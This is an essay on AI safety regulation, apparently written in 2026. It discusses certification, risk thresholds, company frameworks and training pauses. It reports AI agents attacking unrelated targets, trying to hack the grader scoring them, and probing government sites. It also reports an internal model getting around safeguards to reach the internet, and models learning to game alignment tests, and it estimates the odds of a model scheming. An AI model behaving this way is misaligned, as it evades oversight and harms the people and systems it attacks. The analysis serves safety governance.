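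Under the rule, a model outside safety-critical use is exempt from proof only because nobody relies on it for safety. Its developer therefore can't cite the exemption as evidence that the model is safe.

In practice, safety-critical uses are hard to separate from other uses. If an engineer at a water company asks a general chatbot to check a chlorine dose, the chatbot becomes part of a safety-critical task, and probably neither the developer nor the regulator will find out. Khlaaf and West worry that low standards for military AI will gradually become the precedent for civilian systems, such as those used in energy and policing.

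The larger gap is deliberate misuse, since neither a rule about approved uses nor application-level certification covers it. Khlaaf and West can reply that misuse is a matter for security and law enforcement, but then they need another basis for judging whether a developer may release a model that makes cyberattacks easy.

### Scaling the proof to the possible harm

Established assurance already demands more evidence where failure would be worse, as the grading of SILs shows. Applied to AI, the same principle would allow weak models to be deployed on modest evidence and require much more for strong ones.

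Russell has moved towards this view. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. In the talk that Stellar Moments summarised, he suggested that it might be acceptable for an AI system to impersonate a human once a month, but that the chance of human extinction should be perhaps 1 in 100 million a year.

The arithmetic supports something like that second figure, extreme as it looks. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would give each person the same yearly chance of death, which only just meets the upper bound Starr proposed for nuclear power. With 8 billion people alive, it would also mean 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction within a century. At 1 in 100 million, the expected deaths fall to 80 a year and the risk over a century to 1 in a million. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026),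 a Ukrainian news report, says that Russell contrasted his figure with the 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 he attributes to some AI executives.

No developer could currently show that a model meets Russell's limit, and he accepts that nobody can quantify the risk while language models remain so poorly understood. Requiring stronger proof for more dangerous systems would therefore mean withholding the most dangerous ones, but it has the advantage of not holding a letter-drafting tool to the same standard.

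Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, also scales its requirements. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. One option in the proposal would let a government agency fine a developer or stop it from deploying further models if the required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

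This puts the burden of proof in a different place from Russell's rule, and the difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive:

| What the evidence shows | Russell's rule | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is acceptably low | Release | Release |
| The risk is significant | No release | The agency can act |
| Nobody can tell | No release | Release, unless the evaluator counts the uncertainty itself as a significant risk |

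An uncertifiable model usually belongs in the bottom row. Amodei's essay, which accompanied the proposal, compares frontier models to aeroplanes and says that governments should block models that don't meet high safety standards. The comparison fits Russell's rule better than it fits Anthropic's proposal, because an aviation authority doesn't wait for somebody to find a new aircraft dangerous before blocking it. Amodei adds that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material. By September the two men's positions were closer. InternetUA reports that Russell welcomed a passage about certifying models that reach a given level of ability in a later essay by Amodei, but rejected the essay's main proposal to slow AI progress.

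Any scaled rule has to estimate the possible harm before anyone has done the proof, and the available proxies are crude. Anthropic's proposal relies partly on training compute, though Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less of it over time. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Those sequences are closer to what makes an agent dangerous, but they are harder to measure before release, and regulating them does little about a model that gives harmful advice.

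### One model, three levels of proof

Suppose an insurance office uses a general-purpose model to draft letters. The model will sometimes get a date or name wrong, but a clerk reads each letter before posting it, and the worst likely outcome is a complaint or a lawsuit. The office can check a sample of the letters and decide for itself whether the tool is good enough.

The stakes are low because of the task, so they can be higher if the developer also sells the same model as an open-ended chatbot, since some of its users will be in distress. A columnist in The New World reports that Russell has cited transcripts in which an AI system knew that a child was suicidal and offered companionship instead of suggesting a therapist. A developer therefore can't claim the light burden of a letter-drafting tool for a product that people can use for any purpose.

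Now suppose a power company asks the same model which lines to switch off for maintenance. A bad answer could overload the remaining lines and black out a city. The company can run each suggestion through conventional software that calculates the resulting power flows and rejects the suggestion if any line would be overloaded. If the model makes 20 suggestions a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, it will make about 7 dangerous suggestions a year. If the software misses 1 in 1,000 of those, one gets through about every 140 years, provided the software's misses are independent of the model's errors. Most of what the company must prove then concerns the software, which engineers know how to assure.

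The company might also want the model to judge whether a garbled radio message means that a repair crew is clear of a line. The software can't check that, and a mistake could electrocute somebody. Without good evidence that the model judges such messages well, the company shouldn't use it for this job, but it can still use it for letters.

If a newer version of the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, limiting one customer's use no longer limits the harm. Even if the power company uses it only for letters, another customer might use it to attack the power company. The model might also attack without instructions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident that year in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6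 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, although he says similar, less severe incidents have occurred at his own company.

The developer of such a model should have to show that its safeguards stop skilled attackers and that the model won't attack on its own. A developer that can't show this should withhold the model from general release, though it might still supply the model to vetted organisations that defend networks. But a rule about release would not have prevented the incident Amodei describes, because it happened while a grader was still scoring the agents. Collman and colleagues identified this weakness in Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which set standards for deployment and security but none for training.

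### Do company frameworks supply the missing proof?

The reply is right that certification as now practised cannot be the only test. The insurance office would learn nothing useful from it, and no existing certificate covers what a criminal might do with the newer model. But the lack of an accepted way to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. A developer that rejects certification must still offer some other proof of safety, and the obvious candidate is its own safety framework.

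Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concluded that they imply more confidence than the evidence supports. To illustrate this, they add words they think the companies left out. Where Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose a risk of severe harm, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The change matters because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may later prompt the model better or train it further, and so bring out a dangerous ability that the test missed.

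They think a framework should lead to estimates of the chance that the developer fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it can't provide an adequate safeguard, and the risk that remains. Suppose the developer has a 90% chance of success at each of the first three tasks. It would succeed at all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than a quarter of dangerous abilities would go without an adequate safeguard. None of the five frameworks provided for such estimates or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept.

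Anthropic promised in its policy to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. But it left a known risk, highly persuasive models, out of the policy's commitments because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company can exclude a risk after showing that the risk is small, but not because the company doesn't understand it. They contrast Anthropic's approach with that of the petroleum industry, where a risk counts as known only once somebody has documented it and management has either approved a plan to reduce it or explicitly accepted it.

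One objection to their demand for numbers is that the numbers would be guesses. They accept this, but argue that a published guess at least gives critics something definite to dispute. Publishing a guess is a reasonable way to expose disagreement, but it would not make a model any safer, and a precise-looking figure could reassure people who don't know how the company arrived at it. The versions they reviewed are also old. OpenAI's dated from December 2023, and Anthropic has since added regular risk reports.

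The more basic problem remained in September 2026, when Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, described the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent. Cotra notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned to game them. She also finds that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Several proposals, including Anthropic's, depend on independent evaluators, but an evaluator can't confirm that a model is safe enough if the developer has never specified what that means.

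## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

An evaluator can judge a model safe enough only against a limit that somebody has set. Khlaaf and West want society to set that limit as a level of risk. Developers have mostly set their own limits and based them on what a model can do instead of how much harm it is likely to cause. The main defence of limits based on abilities is that developers can test a model's abilities before release, but nobody can yet estimate the risk of a rare, unprecedented disaster well enough to base a release decision on it.

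### Why developers base thresholds on capabilities

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was the first paper to set out this defence in full. It compares limits on training compute, on capabilities and on risk. A compute limit is easy to apply, because a developer can estimate before training how much compute a model will need. But compute is a poor guide to harm, so the paper proposes using it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can test them. A risk limit concerns the harm itself. For example, it might forbid a developer to add more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion.

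Koessler and colleagues prefer the limit on risk in principle, but they think the estimates it depends on are too unreliable. They point to the shortage of past incidents and the poor understanding of why models fail. They add that the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know their models while governments have the intelligence on potential attackers and their capabilities. Finally, a company that must stop at a 1% risk has a reason to estimate it at 0.9%.

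They therefore recommend a compromise. A company should first state how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that level and set its capability thresholds there. Day to day, it should rely mainly on those thresholds. It should also consider the risk threshold in its decisions without being bound by it, so exceeding that threshold might oblige the company to notify a regulator or run more tests.

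If a company chooses a capability threshold without first setting a limit on risk, the threshold could allow any level of risk. The company could unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Starting with a risk limit could even relax some rules. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be too strict if few attackers could get access to the model.

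The defence assumes that capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates, but the difference has narrowed since 2024. Tests have become harder to trust as models have learned to recognise them. They can also be inconclusive. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. Anthropic sensibly applied the protections anyway. Risk estimates have improved in at least one field. The 2025 study of nine kinds of cyberattack linked a model's scores on hacking benchmarks to the expected damage, although the link depended on expert judgement.

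### From a tolerated risk to a test score

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) developed the compromise into a procedure. It begins with a risk tolerance, preferably stated as a probability and an amount of harm per year. If nobody can quantify the harm, the tolerance can be a described scenario with a probability, such as a 10% cap on the yearly chance that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure.

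Analysts then translate the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attackers they stop. If a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching control threshold. Once analysts have modeled how the harm could happen, they can calculate any one of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold from the other two.

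Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society tolerates at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a particular model enables an attack that blacks out a major city. Analysts expect 20 criminal groups a year to attempt this with the model's help. They can roughly estimate the yearly chance of a blackout by multiplying 20 by the chance that a group gets past the safeguards and by the chance that a group with the model's full help succeeds. Experts estimate this chance of success for several scores on the hacking test.

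| Score on the hacking test | Chance that a group with full help succeeds | Yearly chance of a blackout without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 60% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 80% | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 10 | 99% |

A model that scores 40% just meets the tolerance without safeguards, so 40% is the capability threshold. The developer can release a model that scores 80% only if its safeguards stop 99 groups out of 100.

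Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer often has to treat their strength as fixed and limit the model's capabilities instead. If the best available safeguards stop 90% of groups, the developer in the example can't release a model that scores above 60%.

The safeguard target is harder to verify than the score because it concerns whole groups, and a group can try many times. If a filter blocks 99% of individual attempts, a group that makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To be 95% confident that the safeguards stop 99% of groups, the developer would have to test them against about 300 skilled teams and see every team fail. That is hardly practical for each release, so the developer would need other evidence too.

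The least reliable numbers are the experts' estimates in the second column. If the experts have underestimated the chance of success by a factor of ten, a model that scores 40% carries ten times the tolerated risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts narrower questions in structured surveys. For example, a survey might ask which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points.

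The risk model can also omit a route to harm. Analysts might assume that a model helps with biological weapons only through what it learned in training, and overlook that a user can now paste in many specialist papers. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers, including outsiders, to search for dangers without a fixed list, and analysts to revise the risk model when the testers find one. Only this search and the measurements need to be left for the period before release, since the rest of the procedure can be ready before training ends.

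### When a competitor's model is the baseline

The example counts all the blackouts that the model would enable. A developer might instead count only the risk its model adds to what already exists, which researchers call marginal risk. This is often reasonable. For example, a model adds little danger by repeating information that a search engine already provides. But the result depends on what the developer treats as already existing, and some developers have included their competitors' models.

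Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly judged acceptable risk partly by what other developers were doing. Anthropic's policy stated that if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI could make a similar adjustment if it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the other developer. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so this wording may no longer apply.

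As written, Meta's rule was the most permissive. A model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If the rule is read literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither would be critical, because the attacker could have used the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

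The reasoning behind these clauses makes some sense for terrorism, because stronger safeguards on one model may prevent little if a terrorist can already get help from another with weak safeguards. But this is true only if the terrorist knows about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. The reasoning fails for accidents, because bad medical advice from a second model reaches additional people. It also fails for loss of control, because if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing a second with the same chance roughly doubles the risk. The company also has to establish that its competitor's safeguards are weaker, although it can't see most of them.

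Even accurate comparisons could let the accepted level of risk rise. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, when one careless developer gives all the others grounds to lower their safeguards, or gradually, as small increases accumulate. Suppose each new model carries 10% more risk than the competitor's model it replaces at the frontier, and each developer considers 10% acceptable. After 24 releases the risk has grown about tenfold, although every release passed its developer's test. A fixed limit would eventually have stopped the increase, but OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would not, because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards as long as they remain stronger than the other developer's.

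Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies factor in the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

Other industries compare new products with existing ones without relaxing their safeguards. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under their clauses, the companies can instead cite the weakest safeguards among their competitors as a reason to relax their own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a rival had killed more passengers.

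These clauses also complicate Khlaaf and West's claim that developers have taken over deciding how much risk is tolerable. When each company's limit depends on what the others do, they may end up with a level of risk that none of them chose.

### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 4, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the Code specifies its criteria for accepting "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, and determines whether its model meets those criteria. Under Measure 4.2, the developer uses the result to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model.

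CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the estimates with measurable tiers they have defined beforehand. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. This requirement should make it harder for a company to call a risk "acceptable" without explaining what the word means. But each developer writes its own criteria, so two developers could follow the same procedure and accept very different risks.

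The Code doesn't clearly rule out using competitors as a baseline either. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to allow comparison with openly available models for security measures, such as protecting the weights from theft, but leaves unclear whether the same comparison is allowed for safety measures.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards it needs, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry.

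This is essentially Khlaaf and West's position, but a definition alone would change little, given the committee's other findings. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety. AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that anybody will act when its assessment of a model differs from the developer's. The committee therefore also lists as missing the powers to gain access to models, verify safety claims independently and halt deployment. Without those powers, a public limit would depend on the developer honestly reporting that it had exceeded the limit and then stopping.

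The British government agrees that the country cannot rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks, as its AI minister told Parliament in October (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He announced stronger cyber defences, a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and possible changes to a cybersecurity bill. These measures would help the country withstand harm, but they don't establish how much harm is acceptable. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, reported on 30 November that the prime minister had taken up many of its principles (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne has an interest in saying so, and the prime minister described the day as the start of a conversation.

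### What better measurement cannot settle

The measurement defence is a good answer to a demand that developers decide on numerical risk estimates alone. It explains why a company might stop at a test score, and Campos and colleagues show how to connect that score to a probability of harm. But a company can use this defence only if it has made that connection, and most have not published one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in November 2025 that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its capability thresholds. In the institute's July 2025 grades, all five companies assessed scored zero for their process of defining a risk tolerance, although xAI had put part of its tolerance into numbers.

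The defence does not address the demand that someone other than the developer set the limit. In the blackout example, a society that tolerated a 1 in 100 chance would allow a model that scored 60% with no safeguards, while one that tolerated 1 in 1,000 would require safeguards that stop 90% of groups. The two societies could agree on every measurement and still differ on how much danger to accept for the model's benefits, and no test of the model can show which of them is right.

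Public bodies also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly chance regulators accept of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 1 million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Letting a regulator decide therefore wouldn't produce a uniquely correct figure. The argument for it is that the people exposed to the risk can hold a government to account, whereas a developer collects the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm.

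Developers also can't each set the limit alone, for the practical reason that their risks add up. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If ten companies each limit one model to a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout in a given year, the total chance is about 1 in 100. American regulators of rocket launches faced a small version of this problem. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. One regulator could see all three hazards, but no AI company can decide how much of the total risk its competitors may use.

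Researchers who make the measurement defence accept that the developer should not have the final say. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process. They disagree with the critics about what to do in the meantime. Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerance after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, such as aviation.

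A public body could set the tolerated risk and let companies choose the test scores, since developers could reasonably object that regulators lack the expertise to choose scores for models that change every few months. The public body would also have to supply some of the inputs, such as the number of groups planning an attack, which intelligence agencies know better than any AI company.

A regulator that sets the risk tolerance would then have to check the companies' estimates. A developer that can't change the tolerance can still assume 5 hostile groups instead of 20, which cuts the estimated risk by three quarters without making the model safer. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a separate assessor evaluate each step of an attack, so that nobody can steer the final figure, or having the regulator produce its own estimate.

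Even a regulator with that capacity may have no authority over the developer. The Commons committee points out that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. It is seeking evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

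## Is certification too slow for the pace of model releases?

A regulator with a risk limit and authority over developers would still need time to check each model against the limit. Developers now release new models every few months, and a common reply to the critique is that certification can't keep up. People who make this reply often run three arguments together:

- An assessment would be out of date by the time anyone finished it.
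- A developer that waited for one would hand the lead to less careful rivals.
- Nobody can gather the required evidence in the time available.

Answering one of these can leave the others unanswered. For example, a faster procedure would keep assessments current but would not produce evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

### How long certification takes

The Boeing 737 MAX took five years to certify, although it was a new version of an existing aircraft. Boeing applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in January 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017, according to dates that Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, gave the Senate in 2019. The 787, a new design, took about eight years.

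NuScale, an American reactor company, submitted a design to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020 and issued the rule certifying the design in January 2023. For electronic safety devices, IEC 61508 sets no timetable, but manufacturers usually allow several months to certify a simple device and a year or two for one with newly written software.

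AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with another version in between. OpenAI was still describing Astra as an upcoming model in mid-August, and by 17 November the research group Epoch AI was reporting on the abilities of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Certifying NuScale's reactor design | 6 years |
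| Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX | 5 years |
| Certifying a device with new software under IEC 61508 | Roughly 1 to 2 years |
| From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 5 months |
| US government access before a model's release | Up to 30 days |

The 30-day period comes from a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a licensing system in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release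 information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how much officials can test in 30 days.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its latest models, whereas a tester of GPT-4 had had six months.

The table also overstates the mismatch. Aviation regulators work alongside the designers, and Boeing spent much of those five years designing, building and flying the aircraft. NuScale spent more than two of its six years waiting for the NRC to complete a legal procedure after the technical review. If assessors started work when a developer decided to train an AI model, they would have months instead of 30 days.

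A long certification process can still miss serious hazards. Boeing underestimated the hazards of a new piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not catch the mistake before certifying the plane. Regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

### Keeping an assessment up to date

Outdated assessments are a problem only for people who need the newest model. A hospital that has checked one version of a summarising tool can keep using that version, just as airlines fly aircraft that regulators certified decades ago. Checking a new version needn't take long either, since a pharmacist could repeat the 25-hour check of 300 summaries for each release the hospital wanted to adopt. However, the developer may withdraw the old version before the hospital is ready to switch.

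The developer has a harder problem, because its newest model may have dangerous abilities that the previous one lacked. Safety engineers and regulators have found several ways to avoid restarting certification after each change.

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that its owners update as the system changes. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed it in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), because systems in service often depart from what their designers assumed. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They write the argument in a form that software can check for consistency, and attach measurements to its claims. When a measurement leaves its permitted range, the software flags the affected claims for people to re-examine.

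Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop 90% of attempts to get help with hacking, and tests them every week. If the figure falls to 80%, the software flags that claim and every conclusion that depends on it, but leaves the part of the argument about stolen weights unchanged.

This saves work only if most of the argument still holds after the change. An upgrade that makes a model better at many things may undermine every claim about what it can't do. The software also can't flag an assumption that nobody wrote down. If the safety case never mentioned that a model might recognise tests, a new model with that ability would trigger no warning.

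Under American medical-device law, regulators can also approve changes before the manufacturer makes them. Since December 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

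For example, a company might sell software that spots strokes on brain scans. Its plan could let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version, provided it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

A supplier could use such a plan to replace the language model inside a hospital's summarising tool. The model's developer would find one harder to use, because the plan has to specify the changes in advance and developers often discover what a new model can do only by testing it. A regulator can still review a changed design faster by building on its earlier work. The NRC approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application.

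Assessors can also examine how a company develops its models, since its methods change more slowly than its products. IEC 61508 already relies mainly on this kind of evidence for software. In a pilot with nine companies that ended in 2022, the FDA explored whether it could go further by approving software makers with good practices and then reviewing their individual products more lightly. It concluded that it would need new powers from Congress.

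An assessor could check the changes that OpenAI described in August 2026. The company requires stronger isolation for computers that run code written by its models, so that a single breach doesn't by itself give access to the internet. It also monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An outsider could inspect these arrangements once and return regularly to see whether they still work, without starting over for each model.

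Good development practice is weaker evidence of safety for a trained model than for ordinary code. Programmers have decades of experience with which practices reduce mistakes, but nobody has a comparable record for training methods. Who does the checking also matters. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

### Greenblatt's argument about evidence

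None of these methods helps if the necessary evidence doesn't exist. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in January 2025 that it probably wouldn't exist in time for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything people can do on a computer. He estimated that if companies built such AI within four years, they would have less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case for it, meaning one strong enough to show that the chance of catastrophe is very low.

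By "very low", Greenblatt meant less than a 0.25% chance that a company would cause an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. This was his guess at the limit people with typical moral views would accept without outside pressure to hurry. For comparison, he noted that about 0.2% of people under 50 in rich countries die each year. He had some sympathy for a looser limit of 1%.

One obstacle is that a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a safety case has to show that theft is very unlikely. Greenblatt thought this would almost certainly require the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company can withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. He thought no company was likely to reach that level within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.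 A developer could skip this requirement only if stealing the model gave an attacker little advantage over training one.

The other obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt considered a case where the research goes well and the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all give reassuring results. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance of getting such favourable evidence, and even then he would see about a 3% chance that the model was scheming.

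To lower the probability of scheming from 3% to 0.25%, the developer needs a further result that is about 12 times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the odds of scheming have to fall from 0.03/0.97 (about 0.0309) to 0.0025/0.9975 (about 0.0025). Greenblatt puts the factor at 13, but the difference doesn't matter. If every honest model passes a test, a pass is strong enough evidence only if schemers fail about 11 times out of 12, even though they would be trying to pass.

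The calculation makes two simplifications, one that raises the required ratio and one that lowers it. The first is to treat every scheming model as a catastrophe. If only one in three would cause one, the starting risk is 1%, and a ratio of about 4 is enough. The second is to allot the whole 0.25% to scheming, though it also has to cover other dangers, such as theft and people using AI to seize power. If scheming may take up only half of it, and every scheming model still counts as a catastrophe, the ratio rises to about 25.

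Greenblatt considered whether earlier AI systems could do the missing research. On optimistic assumptions, developers would have one year with systems that triple the pace of research and another with systems that multiply it by ten. Those two years would yield 11 extra years of work. He assumed that delays and the difficulty of speeding up safety research would cancel half of this, leaving about 6. Most of the gain would come from the tenfold speedup, and developers would first need good reason to believe that the systems providing it weren't sabotaging the research.

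Two later developments bear on his forecast. In November 2026 Anthropic cited the security of its weights as a main reason for delaying its next model, so at least one leading company was not yet satisfied with how well its weights were protected. The same autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the faster pace to help from AI. Such help could speed up safety research too, but so far it has also brought the more dangerous models closer.

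Greenblatt concluded that companies would go ahead without a high-assurance safety case, but not that the risk would be acceptable. He expected that a company would need to pause for many years to make such a case, and that pausing alone for that long would destroy its ability to compete. He also thought that a company more responsible than its rivals probably shouldn't stop, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from the others. He doubted that companies would pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of catastrophe every year, or about 40% over a decade.

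Critics could cite most of this in their own support. If four years is too short to gather the evidence, that is at least as good a reason to wait longer as to proceed without it. Greenblatt's argument is also about AI that could threaten human survival, so it gives no reason to think that a power company can't collect evidence about the software that checks a model's suggestions.

### Is the pace a choice?

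Critics answer all three arguments more directly by saying that developers choose when to train and release their models. Developers reply that competition leaves them little choice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think fast development has an 80% chance of going well if they do it, and 60% if anyone else does. By their estimate, stopping while others continue would lower the chance of a good outcome.

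The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can use it. OpenAI's leaders could make the same calculation with the names swapped, and both companies would conclude that they should keep going. Greenblatt likewise expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason this way. The calculation also compares racing only with stopping altogether, and leaves out a delay short enough to keep most of the lead.

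By the end of 2026 both companies had tried such delays. OpenAI's began after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It put its largest planned run on hold and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delay to its research.

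OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only once confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Less than eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra was available for Epoch AI to assess, so the pause did not keep new models off the market for long.

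On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

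In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei on two further delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters that detect misuse were good enough for more capable models. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, although Johnson's headline presents it as a delay to the model's release.

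OpenAI announced no new pause in its own statement that day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says developers must continue to build smarter AI.

### What the pauses do to the argument from competition

The pauses disprove the claim that competition rules out any delay. Anthropic put off its next model even though, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic now develops models twice as fast as it did a year ago, it would also lose as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks then.

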